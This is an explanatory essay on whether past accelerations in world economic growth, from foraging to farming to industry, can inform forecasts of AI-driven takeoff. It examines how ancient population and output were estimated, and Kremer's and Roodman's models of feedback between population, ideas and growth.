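# Past accelerations of economic growth as evidence about AI takeoff

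## What growth modes are and why they are cited in forecasts of AI

A growth mode is a long period in which an economy grows at a roughly constant rate. Writers on very long-run growth usually count three in human history (foraging, farming and industry) and compare them by doubling time, which is how long output takes to double. They usually measure output as gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 1998) estimates that world output doubled about every 230,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. In the industrial era, the doubling time is roughly 15 to 25 years. The last doubling in the series used in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (David Roodman, 2020) took 19 years, from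 2000 to 2019.

The dates are also approximate. Hanson starts the forager mode about two million years ago. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, but in his fit it contributes more to world output than foraging only from about 5000 BC. Industrial growth began about 200 years ago. A transition is a shift from one mode to a faster one, and there have been two, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

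Some forecasters infer from this record that growth, having sped up sharply at least twice, may do so again, and they propose AI as the cause. Roodman remarks that hardly anyone foresaw either of the earlier accelerations and calls AI a wild card for this century, since machines may come to do mental work as engines came to do physical work. The inference attracts interest because the past jumps were so large. Growth under farming was about 250 times faster than under foraging, and recent growth is nearly fifty times faster than under farming. Another jump the size of the smaller one would cut the doubling time of world output from 19 years to about five months.

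The case for AI in particular rests largely on its potential to speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of worldwide research effort at less than 5 per cent a year, and estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once the two totals are comparable. Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ enormously, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out scenarios at both ends. In one, which draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12 per cent a year. Another follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade.

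### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time, which in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage rate (the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693). Michael Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives estimates of world population that rise from 5 million people in 5000 BC to 170 million in AD 1. This 34-fold rise is slightly more than five doublings in 5,000 years, so each doubling took about 980 years and the growth rate was about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, a village of a thousand people would have gained seven in a decade, too few for anyone alive at the time to notice. World output grew by about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, and at that rate a 34-fold rise would take just under a century.

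That calculation compares ancient population with modern output, which makes sense only if the ancient economy was Malthusian, meaning that extra output led to more people and income per person stayed near subsistence. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1998) describes such a regime, in which technology advances slowly, population rises in proportion, and output per person stays roughly constant. Population is then a fair proxy for output, and most output figures for years before about 1800 are essentially population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Population has stopped being a good proxy in the last century or two, because incomes have risen while families have shrunk.

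### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays the same, so that the doubling time stays the same as well. It is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. One equation covers both cases:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy or the population, and s is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent B, the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is 0, y^B equals 1 at every size, so growth is exponential at the rate s. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

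Suppose B is 1 and an economy of size 1 is growing at 0.5 per cent a year. Its growth rate rises as it grows, reaching 1 per cent at size 2, so the first doubling takes 100 years instead of the roughly 139 it would take at a constant 0.5 per cent. The second doubling starts at twice the growth rate of the first and takes 50 years.

| Year | Size | Growth rate per year | Years to the next doubling |
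|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 1% | 50 |
| 150 | 4 | 2% | 25 |
| 175 | 8 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 187.5 | 16 | 8% | 6.25 |

If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which approaches 200 years without passing it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 200 years. The tenth ends about ten weeks before the 200 years are up. An economy that had kept growing at 0.5 per cent would not have tripled by then.

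*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fits a curve of this kind to world population and notes the same property, that the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. Each doubling takes exactly half as long as the one before only when B = 1. In general it takes 1/2^B times as long, and the total time for all the doublings is finite for any B above 0. At B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BC, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last, and all of them together take a little over three times as long as the first. Roodman objected that Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay sceptical of the hyperbolic reading, mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0.

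The date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity is its singularity. Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects infinite output. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the singularity to those in physics, which show that a model must break down and some neglected effect must take over. A hyperbola can still describe growth well across a very wide range of sizes before that happens. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account of his work, suggests that one neglected effect is the time new inventions take to spread. Such lags rule out infinite output but still allow enormous output. Growth can also accelerate without a singularity. In Ord's example, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size instead of with a power of it. Such growth eventually overtakes every exponential but does not reach infinity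 in finite time.

### Separate steps or one acceleration

Researchers interpret the same long record in two ways. Hanson describes history as a few exponential modes, each with its own steady growth rate. A new, faster-growing kind of activity starts small inside the old economy and has little effect on total growth until it makes up a large part of the economy, when overall growth speeds up to match. Von Foerster and colleagues, Kremer, and Roodman describe, in different forms, one continuous acceleration in which size itself speeds up growth. In Kremer's version, more people produce more ideas, which raise output, which supports more people. On this view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like fluctuations around a long trend.

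The two views lead to very different ways of forecasting the next acceleration. If history moves in steps, today's growth rate is little help in predicting when the next one will come. Forecasters have to rely on how much the economy grew within each earlier mode, and there have been very few modes. If history is one continuous acceleration, growth should speed up as the economy gets larger, and forecasters can read a date off the fitted curve. Von Foerster and colleagues arrived at Friday 13 November 2026, and Roodman at a median of 2047. But the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily over the past half-century than Roodman's curve predicts. Anyone who holds this view has to explain the discrepancy, either as a pause or as a sign that the pattern has ended.

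Smooth acceleration and a step would also differ in abruptness. With B at 0.55 and a last doubling of 19 years, the next doublings would take roughly thirteen, nine and six years, so the world would have several decades of visibly quickening growth before output first doubled within a year. A step could be much more sudden, and Hanson extrapolates to a doubling time of about two weeks. But a step could also be gradual. In Hanson's preferred fit, the change to farming was sharp and the change to industry was slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sketched how a step might look in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. If an automated sector doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 a year or two later.

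Whether past growth is read as a smooth curve or as a series of separate modes, the broad implications for future growth are similar. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, argues that either reading makes a growth explosion this century plausible, although he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rest on separate modes. Roodman adds that a series of ever faster steps would also end in a singularity if it continued for long enough. Garfinkel favours a different alternative to the smooth curve, in which growth before modern times was irregular, with a rough upper limit that rose from one era to the next.

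### Outside views, reference classes and AI takeoff

Forecasting from past transitions takes an outside view, which relies on the statistics of earlier cases. An inside view works from the details of the case at hand. *Inside outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who can do a fifth of a project each day and so, on the inside view, expects to finish in five days. If that person finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, the outside view predicts that the project will take about thirty days. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers strongly favour the inside view, treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past.

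An outside view requires a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which class to use. One candidate is the series of growth modes since the Stone Age, in which a faster mode followed each of the first two. Another is the leading economies since industrialisation, which have grown at a steady rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that growth in the United States has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification and the computer. He still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the rate, though he expects bottlenecks to slow the rise. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear whether to give more weight to the very long acceleration or to the recent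 stagnation. Roodman's own inside view is that world growth will be 2.5 per cent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and catch-up by poorer countries will end. He presents his curve as a challenge to that view but does not claim that it should override it.

AI takeoff is the period in which AI passes from modest to very large effects on the world. Writers describe it mainly by its speed, which they measure in different ways. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts later, at human-level AI, and ends at superintelligence. Others use world output, and call a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Past transitions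 are most relevant to this last measure, and Daniel Kokotajlo has searched the history of world output for precedents of a sudden jump.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether past growth can inform forecasts of AI. Doubling times come from reconstructed series of population and output, and growth theory offers reasons why a larger economy might grow faster. Statistical work fits both readings to the series and compares them. Archaeology and economic history show how farming and industry arose in particular places and then spread, which world totals don't show. National accounts cover the period since 1870 in far more detail. Energy use and indices of social development offer measures of acceleration besides output, while lists of milestones extend the supposed pattern back through biological and even cosmic history. Comparing mechanisms helps in judging whether AI could set off the kind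 of feedback that drove the earlier accelerations.

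## How world population and output were estimated back to prehistory

Researchers turn a population estimate into a figure for gross world product by multiplying it by an estimate of output per person. For 10,000 BC, Roodman takes a world population of 4 million, assumes that each person produced $400 worth of goods and services a year, and gets $1.6 billion. These amounts are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. The 4 million is an estimate from a calculation that starts with the density of gorillas, and the $400 is a judgement about how little a person can live on.

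### Population before censuses

Genes and archaeological remains could in principle show how many people once lived, but Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, judged that neither is yet good enough to estimate world population over many millennia. Geneticists can date mutations in living people and infer when populations grew or shrank, but only roughly. Archaeologists can count bones, tools or radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more remains. But some deposits are lost over time, and the record is good only for certain regions and periods. Because both methods have these limits, most published world totals are educated guesses.

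The population guess for 10,000 BC comes from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). They estimate that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, ranged over 68 million square kilometres, and assume that a quarter of this was habitable. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat as well as plants, and a meat-eater needs far more land, so McEvedy and Jones set human density at a tenth of the gorilla's. That gives 1.7 million people. *Homo sapiens* later spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled the territory, and the climate improved as the last ice age ended. They conclude that the population was approaching 4 million by 10,000 BC.

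The estimate rests partly on observation, since fossils show roughly where early humans lived and the density matches that of Aboriginal Australians who lived by foraging in modern times. But it also assumes that a quarter of the area was habitable, and if the true share was half, the estimate doubles. McEvedy and Jones mention three other estimates for the same date, which together range from 1 to 10 million. They acknowledge, half-jokingly, that they occasionally guessed at figures.

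For the period before farming, Kremer and Roodman both rely on three figures from a magazine article, *Human Population* (Deevey, 1960): 125,000 people in 1 million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. According to Roodman, the middle figure assumes 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres.

Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and used two newer ones: about 10,000 people some two million years ago, from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues (2000), and half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC, from Kenneth Weiss (1984). Roodman doubts that either is an improvement. Genetic evidence of this kind gives the size of the breeding population from which people today descend, and many more people may have been alive. Weiss assumed an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28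 people per square kilometre, which implies a population of about 9.7 million, roughly twenty times the half million he printed. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained an error. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had obviously improved on them.

The genetic study also depends on the older guesses. An extract in BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* shows that the study's growth curve runs from 10,000 people two million years ago to 6 million at the start of farming, and that the second figure comes from demographers such as Weiss. An exponential curve can be drawn through any two such points, so this one cannot show that growth between them was steady. Hanson's doubling time for foragers is based on similarly little evidence. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, which over two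 million years is one every 230,000 years, his estimate. Deevey's figures give about 200,000 years. The long-run average is therefore fairly robust to the choice of source, but it does not capture booms and collapses along the way.

From 10,000 BC onwards the main source is again McEvedy and Jones. They estimate that population rose slowly to about 5 million by 5000 BC, grew by nearly half in the next thousand years, and roughly doubled in each of the three millennia after that. The familiar doubling time of about a thousand years for early farmers is largely a restatement of those round numbers. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, found many signs that McEvedy and Jones chose a round growth rate first and worked out the population from it. For example, they give 35 per cent of countries exactly the same growth between AD 1 and 1000, and they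 have Austria gaining 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800.

The historians Wrigley and Schofield estimated England's population back to 1541 by starting from the 1841 census and working backwards, using births, deaths and rougher estimates of migration. Few other countries have the records for this. Guinnane argues that where records were missing, McEvedy and Jones tended to infer a place's population from how many people its kind of economy could feed. Growth economists use ancient population as a measure of technology, but if the population figures already assume that better farming meant more people, they can't also serve as evidence for it.

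The figure for AD 1 involves a similar circularity. McEvedy and Jones chose 170 million, although the estimates of the five authorities they compared themselves with averaged nearly 300 million. They relied mainly on their study of the Roman world, but added that 170 million better fits the exponential curve they believed everyone accepted. They suspected that Deevey had reached his figure of 133 million in the same way. Starting from 170 million, population grew by more than half over the next thousand years, to about 265 million, whereas starting from 300 million implies no growth.

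### Uncertainty, copying and interpolation

Another common source is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which maps past population and land use for climate research. Its compilers attach an error band to their totals, and Roodman uses the same band for his own series. The ranges below for dates up to 1900 come from Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?*, a blog post whose figures match HYDE's percentages. The range in the last row is HYDE's band applied to Roodman's total.

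| Date | Error band | Population in millions | Range in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | ±100% | 4.4 | 0.01–8.9 |
| AD 1 | ±75% | 232 | 58–406 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 592 | 444–740 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1,643 | 1,561–1,725 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 6,077 | 6,016–6,138 |

The size of the error in historical population estimates is itself a guess. HYDE's compilers do not say how likely the true population is to fall within their uncertainty ranges, and a range that extends almost to zero is hard to take literally. Other experts have been much more confident. For AD 1000, McEvedy and Jones cite the demographer John Durand for a margin of error of a little over 10 per cent, while HYDE's ranges imply about 46 per cent.

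Published totals share sources, so their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. Roodman notes that where they overlap they rarely differ by more than 30 per cent. But McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from the 1940s, and Kremer, Maddison and HYDE all drew on McEvedy and Jones. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson took his output series from De Long. Other authors also reuse Jean-Noël Biraben's series. In a passage that Newberry quotes, Biraben explained that he had collected published figures for each country, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past.

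Averaging five independent estimates, each with a typical error of 50 per cent, reduces the typical error to about 22 per cent, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. If four of the estimates are copied from the fifth, the error stays at 50 per cent. The U.S. Census Bureau prints several of the series side by side, and some economists have cited its table in support of McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane replies that the agreement is "largely by construction". In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, De Long (1998) likewise writes that the closeness of his sources does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same".

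Interpolation, the filling of gaps between estimates with calculated values, can also mislead statistical tests. If a researcher has estimates for 10,000 BC and 5000 BC and fills in fifty values between them by assuming constant growth, a test that treats those values as data will count them as fifty confirmations of that assumption. Roodman avoided HYDE's population totals for this reason. He thought its evenly spaced figures were useful for climate models but harmful in research that tries to explain population itself.

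Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, gathered population estimates from many sources, discarded those they considered gross errors and smoothed the rest into 206 points since 10,000 BC. They calculated growth rates from the smoothed curve and found that growth accelerated between 10,000 and 5500 BC, a pattern they describe as hidden in the plain population figures. Roodman's table has only two entries for about the same period, 4 million and 5 million. Two figures can't show whether growth sped up between them, and smoothing a larger collection of guesses doesn't supply the missing observations.

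### From people to output

Angus Maddison, an economic historian, produced most of the standard estimates of income before modern national accounts. His world totals cover AD 1, 1000, 1500 and a growing number of later dates. They depend partly on McEvedy and Jones's population guesses. Guinnane found that Maddison changed only 23 per cent of their country populations for the year 1000, and 40 per cent for 1500. Many of his early income figures are also assumptions. De Long reports that for 1500 to 1820 Maddison assumed no growth in income per person in Asia and Africa, 0.1 per cent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2 per cent in Western Europe.

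The $400 is Maddison's estimate of subsistence, a little over a dollar a day. Because incomes in a Malthusian economy stay near that level, Roodman uses the figure for every date up to 10,000 BC. Between then and AD 1, when Maddison's figure is $467, Roodman assumes that income per person rose as population did. His formula gives $404 for 5000 BC, and its only input for that date is a guess about population. Over those ten thousand years his population rises 42-fold and his income per person by 17 per cent, so nearly all the growth in output comes from population. The series can't be used to test whether incomes stayed near subsistence, because he assumed that they did.

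The formula can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land. But Roodman's estimate of world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell, as he points out. Firmer evidence starts late and covers few places. The evidence for France is good from 1280, thanks to wages and prices in sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Historians have reconstructed Britain's accounts in similar detail.

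De Long instead inferred ancient incomes from estimates of population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. Population growth was close to zero in 10,000 BC, which gave him an income of $344 per person. His output figures therefore depend on the population estimates for both the number of people and their income.

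De Long then made a second adjustment, for new kinds of goods. Standard measures capture the falling cost of making old goods but largely miss the value of new ones. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in income per person since then by four. World output grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment, doubling every 25 years on average, compared with 59-fold and every 34 years without it. De Long published both versions, and a third that holds income per person constant before 1500. For 10,000 BC, the adjusted series puts world output at $0.37 billion, the unadjusted series at $1.38 billion and the third at $0.46 billion, all for the same 4 million people. Hanson used the adjusted series, which makes the industrial speed-up larger.

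Roodman rejects both steps. De Long derived his relationship between income and population growth from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, and Roodman sees little reason to apply it to a period when those conditions prevailed. He also objects to the adjustment for new goods, because quality and variety also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, and De Long makes no allowance for that.

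Roodman also found technical faults. Some of the data behind De Long's relationship were themselves interpolated. De Long also smoothed early growth rates by averaging three neighbouring periods regardless of length, so the thirteen years from AD 1 to 14 count as much as the two centuries before them. The results match Maddison's later estimates poorly. In Maddison's estimates, income falls from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. In De Long's, most of the rise comes before 1000, from $404 to $494, followed by a slight rise to $512 by 1500.

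Recent revisions have done little to improve the earliest figures. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden 2023), from the project run by Maddison's successors, covers 169 countries between AD 1 and 2022. Bolt and van Zanden's accompanying survey, *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2025), is mostly about which year's price comparisons to use when ranking countries by income. Newberry found no sound way to combine the project's regional figures into a world total. The world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, starts in AD 1 and still joins Maddison's 2010 figures to the 2023 release and modern accounts. The World Inequality Lab's *WID National Accounts Series* (2025) goes back only to 1800. The latest major version of HYDE that Brilliant Maps lists dates from 2023.

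In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026), De Long returns to the subject with less confidence than before, calling his newer long-run figures guesses that are "not just empirically but conceptually shaky". They are conceptually shaky because nobody is sure what a single number for the world's technology would measure. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he calculates such a number by multiplying income per person by the square root of population, but admits that he would not insist on the square root.

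### What the figures can support

Population growth has sped up even under very pessimistic assumptions about errors in the estimates. If the population in 10,000 BC was anywhere between 1 and 10 million, and HYDE's uncertainty bands hold for later dates, then average growth was at most 0.06 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and at most 0.15 per cent between AD 1 and 1700. Between 1700 and 2000 it was at least 0.7 per cent. Income per person also rose in the modern period, so output accelerated even more than population did.

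The evidence for the earlier speed-up, from foraging to farming, doesn't depend much on the estimates either. On the same assumptions, population growth averaged at least 0.018 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1. If forager populations had grown at even that rate, a population of 10 million in 10,000 BC would have descended from a single couple about 88,000 years earlier. *Homo sapiens* is much older than that, so forager populations must have grown more slowly on average.

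The path between 10,000 BC and AD 1500 is far less certain, and the choice of estimate for a single date can change it. For 5000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 5 million people, while the table in Random Lives gives 19 million. De Long mentions one author, Blaxter, whose figure for around that date is about 40 million, some eight times everyone else's.

| Population in 5000 BC | Yearly growth, 10,000–5000 BC | Yearly growth, 5000 BC–AD 1 |
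|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.0045% | 0.071% |
| 19 million | 0.029% | 0.050% |
| 40 million | 0.046% | 0.029% |

The middle row uses the Random Lives figures for the other two dates, and the first and third rows use those of McEvedy and Jones. The growth rate after 5000 BC rises about sixteenfold in the first row, nearly doubles in the second, and falls in the third. HYDE's range for 5000 BC is nearly as wide as its range for 10,000 BC, so we can't use it to tell which row is closest.

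Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures could account for his results. He raised every output figure in proportion to its error band, then lowered every one, and his projected date moved by only a few years. But this shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, which largely preserves the pattern among them. It doesn't test what would happen if the figure for 5000 BC were several times too low while the figures on either side were about right.

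## Theory of the feedback between population and ideas, and how it broke

Rough population figures can show that growth sped up, but not why it did. Kremer derived the feedback between population and ideas from a few simple assumptions about land, births and invention.

### Kremer's model

The loop depends on nonrivalry, the economists' term for the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but every farmer can use its design. Inventing the design takes the same effort whether ten people copy it or ten million.

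In the model, output depends on technology, people and land. Kremer holds the amount of land fixed and sets it equal to 1, which leaves

Y = A × P^α

Here Y is total output, A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output rises with extra people. α is below 1 because more people have to share the same land, so doubling the population less than doubles output. Income per person is therefore A / P^(1−α), which rises with technology and falls as population grows.

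The Malthusian assumption comes next. Let m be the income per person at which births and deaths balance. Population grows when income is above m and shrinks when it is below, and Kremer at first assumes that it adjusts at once. Income then always equals m, and population is

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent 1−α is roughly the share of output that goes to landowners, which Kremer generously estimates at one third. If the share is a third, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so a 10 per cent improvement in technology supports 33 per cent more people at the same income per person.

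The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of finding something new, however many others there are. If g is the average person's contribution, then

growth rate of A = g × P

Every 1 per cent rise in technology raises population by 1/(1−α) per cent, so

growth rate of P = g × P / (1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect B of 1. If technology had instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would have grown exponentially.

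The equation applies to all the people among whom ideas can spread, so big countries need not grow faster than small ones. In Kremer's example, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. China and India are harder for the theory to explain, because they had vast populations but, for a long time, little research. Crowding may make people poorer, and poorer people may invent less. Kremer calculates that, with land's share at a third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's output of ideas rose faster than the cube of income. He adds that this problem doesn't arise in the model's long run, because population grows only in response to better technology and income stays at m.

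An older theory, from the economist Ester Boserup, also links population to technology, but holds that crowding forces people to adopt better methods out of need. Kremer objects that if need drove invention, people should have put less effort into it as they grew richer, whereas incomes and the pace of technological change rose together.

### When past ideas help or hinder new ones

Kremer's simple version assumes that a given number of people always improves technology by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general idea production function:

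new technology per year = g × P^ψ × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, the model reduces to the simple case. If it is 0, past ideas make no difference and each person adds a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. The exponent ψ (psi) measures the effect of having more people search at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if contact and specialisation make each of them more productive.

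Putting this function into the Malthusian economy gives a scale effect of

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Population growth therefore accelerates whenever ψ is greater than (1−α)(1−φ), which can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find. If land's share is a third, a 26 per cent improvement in technology is enough to double the population. That doubles the number of people looking for ideas, while the difficulty of finding them rises only by the effect of a 26 per cent improvement.

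Land's share matters a great deal here. Kremer also considers a version in which capital grows along with output, and there he sets land's share at a tenth. The table shows B for both shares when ψ is 1.

| φ | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Jones used 0.5 when he simulated growth since 25,000 BC. The bottom row is closer to estimates from modern research. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) cites case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that imply a φ of about −2 when ψ is 1. At that value, the feedback produces strong acceleration if land's share is a tenth and none if land's share is a third. But modern laboratories may be a poor guide to how early farmers found ideas, and we can't tell from the theory which row applies to those farmers.

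If population no longer depends on technology and grows at a fixed rate n, whatever people's incomes, the same function implies that technology's growth rate settles at ψn/(1−φ). Kremer found that a φ of 0.4 and a ψ of 1.2 fit both the distant past and the present. These values give a B of 1 under Malthusian conditions, and technological growth of 2 per cent a year when population grows at the modern rate of 1 per cent. He chose the two parameters to match these two facts, so the fit doesn't test the theory. But it shows that the same process of discovery is compatible with both accelerating growth in the past and steady growth now.

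Technology might also have accelerated because existing ideas made new ones easier to find, with no effect from population. With ψ at 0, φ would have to be about 4 to match the historical acceleration. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, which would have made its growth rate eight times higher if φ were 4. No such increase occurred, so Kremer concludes that the number of people mattered.

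### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

The world has only one history, so Kremer looked for regions with separate ones. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges, which left the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania with almost no contact with one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

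The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which covers only about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

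| Region | Land area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by land area one time in 24 by chance. With Flinders Island included, the chance falls to one in 120. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence for the theory, because Kremer already knew how the regions ranked when he proposed the test, and they differed in much besides size. The Old World may have led because it had better wild plants and animals to domesticate, an advantage that Jared Diamond has stressed and that does not depend on the number of inventors. More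 than half of Australia is desert. The land bridges flooded at different dates, and Kremer counts sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World although few ideas crossed the Sahara.

The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual population densities. Kremer chose the strength of the feedback to match the Old World's density, and the model then predicts less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. Treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region and starting from a larger world population raises the prediction to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, still well short of the actual 0.36. The feedback also has to be about six times stronger than Kremer's estimate from the world population series. Technology in the simple model can only improve, but Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. The comparison is decent evidence that isolation in small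 populations held technology back, but poor evidence for any particular value of B.

### Did better technology make people richer?

Kremer assumed the other half of the loop, that better technology increases population and leaves income per person unchanged. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

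They could not simply compare technology with population density, because dense populations may themselves produce better technology. They used the number of years since most people in a country had taken up farming as a stand-in for technology, after checking that places with an early start later had better transport, communications and industry. But some unknown advantage might have caused both early farming and high density, so they also predicted when farming started from the number of domesticable plant and animal species native to each region in prehistory, and used only the variation in starting dates that this predicted.

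Ashraf and Galor found that, across 147 countries, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with 1.09 per cent more people per square kilometre in 1500, after allowing for soil, latitude, access to water and continent. The method that relied on wild species gave a larger effect, about 2.1 per cent, across 96 countries. The effects on income per person were roughly a tenth as large as those on density and could not be distinguished from zero. The same pattern held over time. Countries whose technology had improved most between 1000 BC and AD 1 gained population over the next thousand years, with little change in income.

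The finding about density is the stronger of the two, though it depends on McEvedy and Jones's population figures, some of which may already assume that better farming fed more people. The finding about income relies on Maddison's estimates, which cover far fewer countries, too few for the test based on wild species. Ashraf and Galor acknowledge that the result would be in doubt if Maddison had filled gaps by assuming a Malthusian world. They cite his statement that he had not, and ran further checks. Even so, his dataset is built partly on assumptions of little or no growth, so the flat incomes in it are weak confirmation.

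### Why constant growth is a special case

In the Solow–Swan model, the usual starting point of growth theory, an economy settles into steady growth because the modeller assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates, unaffected by output. Roodman worked out what happens when output instead feeds back into every input. In his version, people invest part of what they produce in technology, capital, skills and raising children, while wear, forgetting and death reduce these inputs.

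Constant positive growth is then a knife-edge case, occurring only if the parameters balance exactly. The formula for B in Jones's version of Kremer's model works the same way. Growth is steady if ψ equals (1−α)(1−φ), speeds up if ψ is even slightly higher, and slows down if ψ is slightly lower.

Constant output is hardly easier to sustain. With Roodman's illustrative numbers, output could settle at a constant level only if ideas became harder to find so quickly that each doubling of technology cut the yield of a given investment in research to less than a 512th of what it had been. His reworking of American data since 1930 suggests a cut to about an eighth. The instability can also lead to decline. In two of his simulations, the starting amounts of technology, capital and skills differ by a third of one per cent. One economy stagnates for a very long time and then grows explosively around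 1800, a date he arranged by choosing the starting point, while the other sinks into a poverty trap.

The result holds for economies in which every input responds to output. Steady growth can become possible again if even one important input grows independently of output. Population is the obvious candidate, and Jones has suggested it as the most likely source of constant growth. Roodman doubts this, because population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. He treats the steady growth of the leading economies as what needs explaining. That seems fair as a comment on the models, but it doesn't follow that real growth will accelerate again, because the result doesn't apply to the real economy if people no longer have more children when output rises.

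### Acceleration with and without a singularity

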